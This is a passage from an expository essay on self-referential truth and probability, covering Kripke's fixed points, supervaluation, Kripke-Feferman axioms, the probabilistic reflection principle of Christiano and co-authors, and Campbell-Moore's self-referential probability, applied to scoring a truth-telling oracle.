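If M is undefined, its first half is true, so M is true. If M is true, both halves are false, so M is false. If M is false, its second half is true, so M is true. M cannot consistently have any of the three statuses, so no such predicate can exist in the language. The predicate would also break monotonicity, because a sentence can be undefined at one stage and true at the next.

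Kripke's defence is that ordinary speakers have the notion of truth long before they have a notion of groundedness, so a model of ordinary language can leave groundedness out. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Vann McGee, Terence Parsons and Scott Soames reply, in effect, that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact, which a truth predicate need not express. Hartry Field instead extends the language with infinitely many operators for "determinately", each stronger than the one before, so that speakers can say the liar is not determinately true. Critics then construct a sentence that denies its own determinate truth.

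These defences suit a theory of ordinary speech better than they suit an oracle. The phrase "has no true answer" is part of the oracle's objective, and the designers will want to ask the oracle which questions have no true answer. The strengthened liar can be put as the question "Is 'yes' an untrue answer to this question?" The designers would say that it is, since "yes" does not score 1, but an oracle that agreed by answering "yes" would score nothing.

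### Classical laws and supervaluation

Paradoxical sentences may be rare, but sentences built from them can also lack a truth value. If P is undefined, so are "P or not P" and "if P then P". The T-schema can no longer be stated as a general law, because both sides of its instance for entry 3 are undefined. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to the draft in which MIRI researchers proposed probabilities as an alternative, objects that many sentences of interest become undefined in a three-valued logic, not only the pathological ones.

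An operator could run into this at the end of any working day. Suppose the oracle has given ninety-nine true answers and one truth-teller answer. "Were all of today's other answers true?" then has no true answer, so a single idle question can leave the operator without an audit result for the ninety-nine useful ones. If one of the ninety-nine answers had been wrong, the true answer would have been "no".

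Kripke would deny that any law of logic has failed. He argues that logical laws apply to sentences that make a statement, which an ungrounded sentence does not. He may be right about logic, but the operator's question still has no score.

Van Fraassen's *supervaluation* handles gaps in a way that restores the laws of classical logic. A completion extends the two sets until each sentence is in one or the other. A sentence counts as true if it is classically true under every completion, and false if it is classically false under every completion. Entry 3 is true under some completions and false under others, so it remains undefined. But "entry 3 or not entry 3" is true under every completion, and so is everything else that classical logic can prove. This rule is also monotone, because larger sets leave fewer completions, so the stages reach a fixed point as before.

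A designer can recover more laws by admitting fewer completions. If no completion may make both a sentence and its negation true, then "No sentence is true together with its negation" becomes true. If the sentences that a completion makes true must form a maximal consistent set, then "For every sentence, either it or its negation is true" also becomes true. This last restriction also lets the construction solve entries 5 and 6. They contradict each other, so no consistent set contains both. Entry 6 is therefore false at stage 0, which makes entry 5 true at stage 1.

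The drawback is that an "or" sentence can be true when neither side is. Under the last restriction, an oracle would score 1 for agreeing that either entry 3 or its negation is true, but could never score 1 for saying which. Kripke warns that the law "every sentence or its negation is true" needs careful reading, since no fixed point gives every sentence a truth value.

Supervaluation is also harder to capture in axioms. A good axiom system would hold, over the ordinary natural numbers, for exactly those interpretations of "true" that are fixed points. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) reports that the supervaluational theory has no such system. Partly because of this gap, the philosopher Johannes Stern proposed a compromise that combines supervaluation with the strong Kleene rules to reduce the complexity of the result.

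### Closing the gaps and the Kripke-Feferman axioms

Kripke also describes a way to return to classical logic, called *closing off*, which keeps the extension of "true" at a fixed point and makes "true" false of every other sentence. This leaves no truth-value gaps. "Entry 3 is not true" is now true, and so is "Neither entry 3 nor its negation is true", so we can say in the language which sentences had no truth value at the fixed point. The T-schema holds in a restricted form: if S or its negation is true, then S is true if and only if S.

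But entry 3 reads "Entry 3 is not true", so it is now correct even though the word "true" does not apply to it. Kripke concludes that "true" here describes the language before the closing off. The truth predicate for the closed-off language again belongs to a metalanguage.

The logician Solomon Feferman turned this picture into a classical axiom system known as KF, for Kripke-Feferman. Its axioms follow the rules that build the extension. A conjunction is true if and only if both parts are true, and the negation of a conjunction is true if and only if the negation of at least one part is. "S is true" is true if and only if S is. KF has no axiom that the negation of a sentence is true whenever the sentence is not, because neither entry 3 nor its negation is in the extension. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) explains, Feferman offered KF as a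 way to spell out everything someone implicitly accepts by accepting arithmetic, using one truth predicate instead of a hierarchy.

KF alone leaves the liar undecided. There are two ways to strengthen it, and both give odd results:

- With the added axiom that no sentence is both true and false, KF proves entry 3 and also proves that entry 3 is not true.
- With the added axiom that every sentence is true or false, KF proves that entry 3 is true and also refutes it.

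An oracle that followed the first theory would assert entry 3 and then, if asked, deny that its assertion was true. This would be a strange result for an oracle with a truth objective. The theory is consistent and the oracle would be reasoning correctly from it, but the word "true" would no longer pick out the answers the oracle has reason to give.

William Reinhardt, and later Andrew Bacon, found that the problem extends well beyond KF. Suppose a classical theory has a predicate "healthy" and proves the T-schema for all healthy sentences. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C equivalent to "If C is healthy, then C is not true."

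1. Suppose that C fails. Then C is healthy and true. By the T-schema for healthy sentences, C holds, which is a contradiction. So C holds.
2. Suppose that C is healthy. Since C holds, the T-schema makes C true. But C then states that it is not true, which is another contradiction. So C is not healthy.

The theory therefore proves both C and that C is not healthy. Newer systems, such as Feferman's DT and Kentaro Fujimoto and Volker Halbach's CD, have a separate predicate for "determinate" and can prove that the liar is not determinate, but they also prove a sentence like C. A designer who used one of these systems to train the oracle could not assume that everything it proves is a well-behaved answer.

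### How hard the least fixed point is to compute

No program can compute the least fixed point over arithmetic, because the fixed point includes all the true sentences of arithmetic. Kripke's truth predicate is even harder to compute than arithmetical truth. A sentence is true in the least fixed point exactly when every collection of evaluated sentences that obeys the rules contains it as true. Once sentences have code numbers, this is a Π¹₁ condition, meaning that it consists of "for every set of numbers" followed by an ordinary arithmetical condition.

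Kripke reports that, over arithmetic, the sets that formulas can pick out in the least fixed point are exactly the Π¹₁ sets. The set of true sentences is one of them, because the predicate "true" picks it out. Every other Π¹₁ set reduces to it, since a number belongs to such a set exactly when putting the number into the formula that picks out the set gives a true sentence. The set of true sentences is therefore Π¹₁-complete, or as hard to decide as any Π¹₁ set. The stages stop at the first nonrecursive ordinal, written ω₁ᶜᴷ, which is the smallest ordinal for which no program can compute an ordering of that length. Meadows, in *Infinitary Tableau for Semantic Truth*, gives a direct proof of this using infinite proof trees.

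Supervaluation also gives the Π¹₁ sets over arithmetic, but other choices can give more complex sets. John Burgess surveyed the many sets that could represent truth on fixed-point and revision theories, and Kremer summarizes their complexity as ranging from Π¹₁ or Σ¹₁ to Π¹₂ or Σ¹₂. A Σ¹₁ condition has "there is a set" where a Π¹₁ condition has "for every set", and Π¹₂ and Σ¹₂ conditions combine both.

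The objective is still defined, because a question such as "Is there an odd perfect number?" has a true answer whether or not anyone can find it. Many practical cases are also far easier than the general one. If a log has n entries that refer only to one another and to facts the scorer can check, every useful round of evaluation gives at least one more entry a truth value, so the process ends after at most n useful rounds. The six entries above need two. With unrestricted arithmetic, however, any program that never scores a question wrongly will leave some grounded questions unscored.

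## The probabilistic truth predicate of Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász

Kripke's gaps keep the word "true" consistent, but a gap carries little information. If no answer today was false, an operator who asks whether all of them were true gets the same non-result whether one of them lacks a truth value or all of them do. In 2013 Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google circulated a draft called *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, which proposed giving every sentence a probability. Its language has a symbol for "the probability of" instead of a truth predicate. The symbol applies to every sentence of the language, including those that contain it.

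Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász were thinking about AIs that build successors, not about oracles. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, explains that a mathematical system can only prove the soundness of weaker systems. If an AI built only successors it could prove sound, each generation would therefore seem to be mathematically weaker than the last. Christiano brought the idea of a probability predicate to a week-long MIRI workshop, where the group showed that version after version of it failed. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found one that seemed to work.

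### Coherent probabilities on sentences

Let T be a consistent theory, such as arithmetic or set theory. A *model* of T is a structure in which all the axioms of T hold, and every sentence of the language is either true or false in each model. A function P from sentences to numbers is *coherent* if we can distribute a total weight of 1 over the models of T so that, for every sentence S, P(S) is the total weight of the models in which S is true.

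Suppose that T leaves two sentences A and B open, and that the total weight is 0.2 for models in which both are true, 0.3 for those in which only A is true, 0.1 for only B, and 0.4 for neither. Then P(A) is 0.5, P(B) is 0.3, and P(A or B) is 0.6. "A or not A" has probability 1 because it is true in every model. Unlike the values in Kleene's tables, the probabilities of the parts do not in general determine the probability of a compound sentence. With other weights, P(A) and P(B) could stay the same while P(A and B) took any value from 0 to 0.3.

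This is close to supervaluation, but a coherent distribution also measures the share of models that make a sentence true when not all of them do.

The draft describes the same functions by three axioms:

1. P(S) = P(S and R) + P(S and not R), for all sentences S and R.
2. Every tautology has probability 1.
3. Every contradiction has probability 0.

Readers of *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* noticed that these axioms don't seem to guarantee that "A and B" has the same probability as "B and A". One fix is to require that logically equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. The third axiom then follows from the first. If C is a contradiction, "C and C" and "C and not C" are both equivalent to C, so the first axiom gives P(C) = P(C) + P(C), and P(C) must be 0.

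One can recover weights on models from the repaired axioms by building a theory at random. The construction goes through a list of all sentences. When the earlier choices leave a sentence undecided, the sentence is added with its conditional probability given those choices, and if it is not added, its negation is. The resulting theory is complete and consistent, so it has a model, and it contains S with probability P(S).

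From here on, P is a coherent distribution that gives probability 1 to everything T proves, and "P is certain of S" means that P(S) = 1. This is a strong idealization, because P is certain of every theorem of T, no matter how long its shortest proof is.

### The reflection principle

The language also needs a way to refer to these probabilities. Let Pr(#S) be a term of the language meant to denote the probability of S, while P(S) is the actual probability. Coherence alone doesn't connect the two, so a coherent P can assign probability 1 both to S and to the statement that Pr(#S) is not 1.

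The obvious requirement is that, for every sentence S and all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(S) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(#S) < b) = 1.

No coherent P satisfies this. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "Pr(#G) < 1", or informally, "My probability is below 1."

1. Suppose that P(G) is below 1. Reading the requirement from left to right, P is certain that Pr(#G) is below 1. But that claim is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
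2. So P(G) = 1, and P is certain that Pr(#G) is below 1. Reading the requirement from right to left, P(G) is below 1, which is another contradiction.

The authors keep only the left-to-right half, which they call the *reflection principle*:

If a < P(S) < b, then P(a < Pr(#S) < b) = 1.

Setting a to −1 removes the lower bound, and setting b to 2 removes the upper bound. For example, if P(S) is below 0.4, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr(#S) is below 0.4.

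The principle has a contrapositive that recovers much of the other half:

If P(a ≤ Pr(#S) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(S) ≤ b.

To see why, suppose that P(S) is above b. By reflection, P assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr(#S) is above b, so it assigns probability 0 to the claim that Pr(#S) lies between a and b. The same argument applies if P(S) is below a. Therefore, if P assigns positive probability to a claim of this form, the claim is correct about P.

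Coherence prevents P from satisfying half of the principle trivially by being certain of every claim "a < Pr(#S) < b", because Pr(#S) denotes a single number in each model and that number can't be both below 0.4 and above 0.6. One reader of Yudkowsky's post had asked about this possibility, and others doubted that half a principle could have much content. P also can't satisfy that half by using only the probabilities 0 and 1. Let H be equivalent to "Pr(#H) < 0.5". If P(H) were 0, P would be certain that Pr(#H) is below 0.5, which would make P(H) equal to 1. If P(H) were 1, similar reasoning would make it 0.

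Another reader suggested closed intervals, and one of the authors replied that they had tried these "a fair bit" without success. The sentence G shows what goes wrong. P(G) can't be below 1, for the same reason as in step 1. But if P(G) is 1, a principle for closed intervals makes P certain that Pr(#G) is between 1 and 2 inclusive, so P(G) would have to be 0.

### The 30% question

The permitted value for G is extreme, so a *threshold question* shows the principle more clearly. Yudkowsky's example is the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." For an oracle, it becomes "Is the probability you give to 'yes' on this question below 30%?" Let W be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(#W) < 0.3".

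| Supposed value of P(W) | What reflection makes certain | Value that W must then have |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Pr(#W) is above 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.29 | Pr(#W) is below 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Pr(#W) lies in every open interval around 0.3 | No conflict with 0.3 |

Any value above 0.3 fails for the same reason as 0.5, and any value below 0.3 fails for the same reason as 0.29, which leaves only 0.3. Every open interval around 0.3 contains numbers on both sides of it, so reflection doesn't determine whether Pr(#W) is below 0.3. W is equivalent to the claim that Pr(#W) is below 0.3, so P assigns that claim probability 0.3 and its negation probability 0.7.

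An oracle with these probabilities could give a firm "yes" when asked whether its probability for W is above 0.2999, or whether it is below 0.30001. It would be unsure only about which side of 0.3 the value is on. The same argument works for any other threshold above 0 and up to 1, and a threshold of 1 gives G again.

### Why such a distribution exists

The argument about W shows what value a reflective P must give to one sentence. It doesn't show that any P gives suitable values to all sentences at once, and sentences can refer to one another's probabilities in complicated ways.

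W illustrates the idea of the proof. Take a provisional distribution Q and a second distribution under which Pr matches Q to any finite precision. The second distribution must give W probability 1 if Q(W) is below 0.3, and probability 0 if Q(W) is above 0.3. If Q(W) is exactly 0.3, it may give W any probability from 0 to 1.

When the second value is plotted against the first, the graph runs along the top until 0.3, drops down a vertical segment, and then runs along the bottom. The diagonal, where the two values are equal, crosses the vertical segment at height 0.3. Without that segment, the graph would jump over the diagonal and there would be no solution. A reader of Yudkowsky's post had seen something similar in electronics. He short-circuited a NOT gate, suspecting that it might oscillate between 0 and 1, and the voltage settled somewhere in between.

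The full proof applies the same idea to all sentences together.

1. Let 𝒜 be the set of coherent distributions on the extended language that are certain of T. Each one is a point with one coordinate per sentence.
2. 𝒜 is non-empty. T is consistent, so it has a model, and one can put all the weight on that model.
3. 𝒜 is convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. Mixing two distributions just mixes their weights on models.
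4. 𝒜 is compact. The space of all lists of numbers between 0 and 1 is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. 𝒜 is a closed part of that space, because each of its conditions is an equation between finitely many coordinates, and such equations still hold in the limit.
5. The *reflection axioms* of a distribution Q are the sentences "a < Pr(#S) < b" for every S and every rational interval (a, b) that contains Q(S). Let f(Q) be the set of all members of 𝒜 that are certain of Q's reflection axioms.
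6. f(Q) is non-empty, because the axioms of T don't mention Pr, so some model of T gives Pr exactly the values of Q. It is convex for the same reason as 𝒜.
7. The map f has a *closed graph*. Suppose that distributions Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, that distributions P₁, P₂, … approach P, and that each Pₙ is in f(Qₙ). If Q(S) lies in an open interval, so does Qₙ(S) for all large n. Those Pₙ are then certain that Pr(#S) lies in the interval, and so is their limit P. Hence P is in f(Q).
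8. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to maps with these properties, and shows that some P is a member of its own f(P).

Such a P is certain of its own reflection axioms, as the reflection principle requires.

Step 7 depends on the intervals being open. If they were closed, Q(S) could lie on an endpoint while every Qₙ(S) lay outside, and the argument would fail. Step 6 depends on the axioms of T not mentioning Pr. One reader pointed out that this limits the use of Pr in set theory, for example in defining sets by a condition about probabilities. He proposed requiring only that T be consistent with the reflection axioms of every coherent distribution, and one of the authors agreed that this looked sufficient.

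### What probabilities offer that gaps do not

In MIRI's excerpt from the draft, Christiano et al. object to Kripke's approach partly because it sets no bound on how many sentences stay undefined. With probabilities, every sentence has a value, and every law of classical logic has probability 1. The authors add that most meaningful assertions are uncertain anyway, so little is lost if a few more have intermediate probabilities.

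In the operator's audit question, suppose that P assigns probability 1 to each of the ninety-nine useful answers and 0.8 to the remaining answer, a probabilistic truth-teller. Then the probability that all hundred are correct is 0.8, and the probability that at least ninety-nine are correct is 1. The truth-teller no longer stops the operator from learning about the other answers.

The strengthened liar is also less of a problem here. In Kripke's theory, it relied on a status that the language couldn't express. Here the values are numbers between 0 and 1, and sentences can already refer to them through Pr. "My probability is below 1" is about as close as the language comes to "I am not true", and it has the ordinary value 1.

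Christiano and his co-authors conclude that Tarski's result comes, in a way, from insisting on complete certainty, which requires infinite precision. In a reply to readers, one of them compared the remaining error to floating-point error in programming. He would have preferred exact statements, but he also never relies on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers when he writes code.

### Certainty about infinitesimals

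The value 1 for G, "My probability is below 1", is odd, though, because it makes G false as a claim about the actual P. A reader raised this as a possible flaw, and one of the authors answered that P can be mistaken about itself by an infinitesimal amount. In the models, Pr(#G) is slightly less than 1.

"Infinitesimal" is meant literally here. Take a sentence Z equivalent to "Pr(#Z) = 0", or "My probability is 0."

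1. Suppose that P(Z) is above 1/n for some whole number n. By reflection, P is certain that Pr(#Z) is above 1/n, so Z has probability 0, a contradiction.
2. So P(Z) is 0, and P is certain that Pr(#Z) is not 0.
3. By reflection, P is also certain that Pr(#Z) is closer to 0 than 1/n, for each whole number n.

Outside a set of weight zero, then, every model gives Pr(#Z) a nonzero value that is closer to zero than any ordinary fraction. Logicians call models with such extra numbers *non-standard*. The authors had seen this consequence and accepted it.

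One participant in the discussion suggested thinking of Pr as the exact but non-standard value and of P as the same value with the infinitesimal part rounded off. This fits the mathematics well, but some of the oracle's answers are still strange. If T is set theory and an operator asks whether there is a whole number n such that Pr(#Z) differs from 0 by more than 1/n, the oracle is certain that there is. But if the operator asks about 1, 2, 3 and so on, the oracle is certain each time that the number does not meet the condition. Such a distribution fails the Gaifman condition, which ties a general claim's probability to those of its instances.

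Changing the weights doesn't remove the problem. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proves that every coherent, reflective P gives probability zero to any set of standard theories, meaning theories about ordinary numbers only. It traces this to *countable additivity*, the usual rule for adding the weights of infinitely many separate sets. The rule implies that if P gives probability 1 to each claim in a sequence, it also gives probability 1 to all of them holding together, and step 3 provides such a sequence.

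The post then constructs a measure on standard theories that satisfies the reflection principle but is only finitely additive. This is similar to a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every number has probability 0. For any n, the winning number is certain to be larger than n, yet the winner is always an ordinary whole number. A designer can therefore have ordinary numbers in the models, but can no longer infer from certainty about each claim that all of them together are certain.

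The distribution can't concentrate its weight on a single model either, for a reason one reader sketched. For any sentence S with positive probability and any number p between one third and two thirds of P(S), there is a sentence S₂ equivalent to "S holds, and the probability of 'S and S₂' is below p." By the same reasoning as for the 30% question, "S and S₂" has probability p. This splits S into two parts, each with less than two thirds of its probability. Since the split can be repeated indefinitely, any complete description of the world must have probability zero.

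### What the system cannot assert about itself

The oracle's designers might want it to confirm that its probabilities obey the reflection principle. It can confirm each instance. For example, if P(S) is 0.42, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr(#S) lies between 0.41 and 0.43. But the oracle cannot confirm the general principle, as G again shows.

Let U be the claim that Pr obeys the reflection principle for all sentences and gives equivalent sentences equal probabilities. Suppose that U holds in some model and that Pr(#G) is below 1 there. The reflection principle then gives the claim "Pr(#G) < 1" a Pr-value of 1 in that model. Since this claim is equivalent to G, Pr(#G) is also 1, which contradicts the assumption. U therefore implies that Pr(#G) is 1, and hence that G is false. But P assigns G probability 1, so P(U) is 0, and the oracle would assign probability 0 to a correct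 general description of its own probabilities.

This bears directly on the authors' original aim, because an AI that is to trust its successor needs general statements about the successor's reasoning, not just a separate check for every sentence. The *Walkthrough* reports that the authors could weaken the principle further, but did not know of a version that captured the interesting behaviour and was both true of P and asserted by P. Yudkowsky also said in his announcement that the result doesn't yet solve the problem of self-modification.

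The proof shows that a suitable probability function P exists but not how to find one. With unrestricted arithmetic, no program can compute P, and one of the replies to the post states a stronger limit. No program that always halts can give more than 1/2 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and less than 1/2 to every sentence those axioms refute. Suppose a program did, and let D be equivalent to "This program gives D at most 1/2." Because the program halts on D, the axioms can prove what value it gives. If the program gives D more than 1/2, the axioms refute D, and if it gives D at most 1/2, they prove D. The program is wrong either way. The natural response is to ask for probabilities that improve over time, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) showed how to compute in *Logical Induction*.

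### Truth-tellers and Löb sentences

Reflection determines the probability of W exactly, but it constrains the probabilities of truth-tellers much less. Maurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, considers a sentence V equivalent to "Pr(#V) > a", for some a between 0 and 1. If P(V) is above a, P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(#V) > a", so P(V) is 1. If P(V) is below a, P assigns that statement probability 0, so P(V) is 0. The only other possibility is that P(V) equals a. Maurmann couldn't rule out any of these three values.

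All three values occur, as one can show by restricting the existence proof to distributions that give V the chosen probability. For the value 1, if Q is such a distribution, its reflection axioms include the claim that Pr(#V) is above a, so every member of f(Q) also gives V probability 1. By Kakutani's theorem, there is then a fixed point among these distributions. The same argument works for 0. For the value a, one must also discard the members of f(Q) that don't give V probability a. Some always remain, because one can mix models in which Pr(#V) is infinitesimally above a with models in which it equals a.

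An objective that scores the oracle by P is therefore underdetermined until a designer chooses one P from many. Choosing among Kripke's maximal fixed points is arbitrary in the same way. Kripke's construction also has a least fixed point, which avoids that choice, but Kakutani's theorem doesn't single out any of its solutions.

The choice of P can matter for hypothetical questions. One reader of Yudkowsky's post described an agent choosing between option B, which pays 5, and option A, which pays 10 if a certain threshold sentence is false and 0 if it is true. The sentence has probability 0.1, so option A is worth 9. Yet, as far as the reader could tell, some coherent and reflective P assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing B and a high probability to the sentence conditional on the agent choosing A, which makes B look better. Another participant had encountered similar cases. Reflection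 puts almost no limit on probabilities conditional on an event to which P assigns probability 0.

Classical logic does settle one kind of truth-teller. Löb's theorem concerns theories of arithmetic whose axioms a program can list. If such a theory proves "If S is provable, then S", it also proves S. A sentence claiming its own provability is therefore provable. The theorem also implies that the theory can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, because it can prove "If S is provable, then S" only if it proves S.

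The theorem formalizes a well-known joke. Let L be the sentence "If L is true, then Santa Claus exists." If L is true, then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have now proved L, so L is true and Santa Claus exists.

Maurmann hoped that a probabilistic version of this argument would settle the truth-tellers. Let θ be any sentence, and let L be equivalent to "If Pr(#L) > 0, then Pr(#θ) = 1."

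1. Suppose that P(L) is above 0. By reflection, P is certain that Pr(#L) is above 0.
2. In every model where L and "Pr(#L) > 0" both hold, Pr(#θ) is 1. So P gives positive probability to the claim that Pr(#θ) is 1.
3. By the contrapositive of reflection, P(θ) is 1.

This proves that if P(L) is above 0, then P(θ) is 1. L is the same statement with Pr in place of P. The classical argument would next assert L, but that step fails here because L amounts to "Pr(#L) is at most 0, or Pr(#θ) is at least 1." These bounds are closed, and reflection guarantees certainty only about open ones. If θ is not certain, P(L) is 0, so the oracle would deny L with complete certainty even though the condition it expresses holds for the actual probabilities.

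Small changes to the thresholds don't help, because Step 1 needs an open condition on the probability of L, while asserting the whole conditional would need a closed one. Maurmann thinks a defender of the reflection principle has to accept this result, but finds it less bad than it looks. The failure also has a benefit, since it allows every closed claim about P to be true whenever P assigns it positive probability. By contrast, a theory that proved, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if provable in the theory would, by Löb's theorem, prove everything.

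### Printed numbers

All of these questions are about Pr, whose value may differ from the actual probability by an infinitesimal. An oracle has to output something, however, and an output is a finite string of characters. Suppose that a user asks it to reply with a probability:

"Will the number you print in reply to this question be below 0.3?"

If the oracle prints 0.3 or more, the printed number is not below 0.3, so the correct probability was 0 and the oracle is off by at least 0.3. If it prints less than 0.3, the correct probability was 1 and the oracle is off by more than 0.7. The smallest possible error is therefore 0.3, when the oracle prints exactly 0.3, and this is far from infinitesimal.

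The reason is that a printout reveals an exact value. The reflection principle avoids contradiction because P is never certain that Pr(#W) is exactly 0.3, but anyone who reads the log can be certain that the oracle printed exactly 0.3. A distribution conditioned on the printout would give the statement "The printed number is below 0.3" a probability of 0 or 1, and either value is coherent. But the oracle can't print the correct value, because if it prints 0, the correct value is 1, and if it prints 1, the correct value is 0. The objective is therefore defined for this question but can't be satisfied, as with the liar question about output.

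Rounding doesn't restore the slack. Suppose the oracle rounds its internal probability to two decimal places before printing it. The printed number is below 0.3 if the internal value is below 0.295, so under the theory, the internal value should be 0.295 and the oracle should be uncertain which way it will round. But it has to print either 0.29 or 0.30, and either will be badly wrong.

The comparison with floating-point numbers doesn't help either. A programmer can avoid exact comparisons in his own code, but here the user makes the comparison, and the log contains the exact digits. A question about a number stored in the oracle's memory raises the same problem, since that number also has finitely many digits.

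The theory does not resolve the liar question about output either. Suppose that the oracle answers "yes" when its probability for "yes" is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. For "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", the theory gives "yes" a probability of exactly 1/2. This internal value is consistent, but the oracle must still answer "yes" or "no", and either answer is false. A probability of 1/2 would describe the output correctly only if the oracle chose its answer at random.

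## Probabilities built on Kripke's construction and on revision

Christiano and his co-authors gave every sentence an exact probability, but their oracle had to hold firm beliefs about infinitesimals. Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper avoids the infinitesimals, since its probabilities concern only ordinary whole numbers, but it has to give some sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

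Campbell-Moore's doctoral thesis, *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), adapts an everyday example in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her degree of belief that she will be promoted is not 1/2 or more. Andy Egan and Adam Elga have argued that a rational person in Alice's position should never come to believe this about her boss. Campbell-Moore replies that this does not avoid the problem in general, because one can prove in arithmetic that a sentence with the same structure exists.

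### Worlds that carry probabilities

Her construction begins with a set of possible worlds, each of which settles every fact that doesn't involve truth or probability. Each world w also has a measure m_w, which gives the probability the agent assigns to each set of worlds if w is actual.

Suppose an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws one and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. In the yellow world, the agent is certain that she is in that world. In the blue and red worlds, she assigns probability 1/2 to each of those two.

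Kripke's stages then run in all the worlds at once, with Kleene's rules for "not", "or" and "there is". A new rule covers probability. In world w, the sentence "The probability of S is at least r" is

- true if m_w gives r or more to the worlds where S is already true,
- false if m_w gives more than 1 − r to the worlds where S is already false,
- undecided otherwise.

In the second case, the probability of S could not reach r even if S became true in every world where it is still undecided. The rule is monotone, so the stages reach a fixed point as before.

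For the urn, "The probability of blue is 1/2" becomes true in the blue and red worlds one stage after the colours are settled. A stage later, the agent is certain of that sentence too. Another example is a sentence that is true in one world, false in a second and undecided in a third, each with measure 1/3. Its probability has the range from 1/3 to 2/3, so it is at least 0.3 and not at least 0.7, but whether it is at least 0.5 is undecided.

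### "My probability is below 1/2"

Let π be equivalent to "The probability of π is below 1/2." It starts undecided in every world. It can become true in a world only if it is already false in worlds with more than half the measure, and it can become false only if it is already true in worlds with at least half. Neither condition holds at the start, so π stays undecided and the range for its probability runs from 0 to 1.

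Other starting assignments don't help an agent who knows her own probabilities. Each world then gives measure 1 to the worlds that share its measure, and π has the same status in all of them. If π were true in those worlds, its probability would be 1, so it would be false. If π were false in them, its probability would be 0, so it would be true.

An agent who is wrong about her own probabilities can avoid the paradox. If there are two worlds, each of which gives measure 1 to the other, then there is a fixed point at which π is true in the first and false in the second. In the first world the agent gives π probability 0, so π's claim that its probability is below 1/2 is true. In the second she gives π probability 1, so the claim is false.

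The thesis also gives a version of the truth-teller, in which a yoga student can do a handstand if and only if she believes to degree 1/2 or more that she can. The least fixed point again gives the range from 0 to 1. But if the student knows her own probabilities, other fixed points give 1 or 0, which never happens with π.

A range from 0 to 1 is a legitimate result, but it doesn't help an oracle that has to print one number. Campbell-Moore's final proposal closes off the fixed point, as Kripke did, by making every undecided claim of the form "The probability of S is at least r" false. This restores classical logic, but for π, "at least 1/2" and "below 1/2" are now both false. A sentence claiming that its own probability is *not at least* 1/2 is therefore true, while one claiming that its own probability is *below* 1/2 is false. Most users would take these for the same question, but an objective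 based on the closed-off model would reward opposite answers.

Some laws of probability also fail. If λ is the liar sentence, "0 = 0 or λ" has probability 1, but "λ or not λ" has the range from 0 to 1. The thesis develops a second version, based on supervaluation, that is close to *imprecise probabilities*, in which a set of probability functions represents an agent's beliefs. Each function assigns "λ or not λ" probability 1, even if the functions disagree about λ.

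### Introspection through a truth predicate

An oracle that knows its own probabilities should, it seems, satisfy two conditions:

- If P(S) is at least r, then P is certain that it is.
- If P(S) is not at least r, then P is certain that it is not.

The two conditions contradict the laws of probability when applied to π with a threshold of 1/2. If P(π) is at least 1/2, the first condition gives the negation of π probability 1, so P(π) is 0. If P(π) is below 1/2, the second condition makes P(π) equal to 1. The philosopher Michael Caie has used this conflict to question whether rational beliefs must obey those laws.

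Campbell-Moore changes the conditions instead. In her version, if the sentence "P(S) is at least r" is *true*, then P gives it probability 1, and the same goes for "P(S) is not at least r". At a consistent fixed point, neither sentence about π is in the extension of "true", so neither condition applies. For the blue ball, the conditions are as strong as before. She proves that they hold at every fixed point if each world gives measure 1 to the worlds that share its measure.

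The strategy comes from Johannes Stern's work on necessity, where only the truth predicate can be used to move between a sentence and its quotation. A simpler repair keeps the first condition unchanged and drops the second. Campbell-Moore notes that this is also consistent in her setting but doesn't recommend it, because it isn't systematic. The reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors avoids the contradiction differently. It requires P to give probability 1 to true statements that one of its values lies in an open interval, but doesn't require this for true statements of the exact value.

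### The Gaifman condition

A probability assignment satisfies the *Gaifman condition* if, for every property F that the language can express,

P(some number has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0 has F, or 1 has F, …, or n has F).

Campbell-Moore reports that the construction of Christiano and his co-authors badly fails this test, and credits the observation to the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. Her example uses the sentence G, "My probability is below 1". As in the earlier example with Z, P assigns probability 1 to the claim that some whole number has a certain property, but probability 0 to the claim that any given finite list contains such a number.

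The oracle would therefore tell an operator searching for n that the search is certain to succeed, but also that it is certain not to have succeeded by a million, or by any other number the operator names. If the numbers are ordinary ones, either there is no such n and the first answer is wrong, or there is one and the second answer is wrong for n and every larger number.

In Campbell-Moore's semantics the condition has to apply to ranges, so the lower end for "some number has F" must be the limit of the lower ends for the finite lists, and likewise for the upper ends. She proves that this holds at every fixed point if the measures are countably additive. Every world contains only the ordinary numbers, and by Kleene's rule "some number has F" is true in a world only if F is true there of a particular number. The set of worlds where "some number has F" is true is therefore the union of the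 growing sets of worlds where the finite lists contain a case, and a countably additive measure of that union is the limit of the measures of those sets. The same argument, applied to falsity, covers the upper ends.

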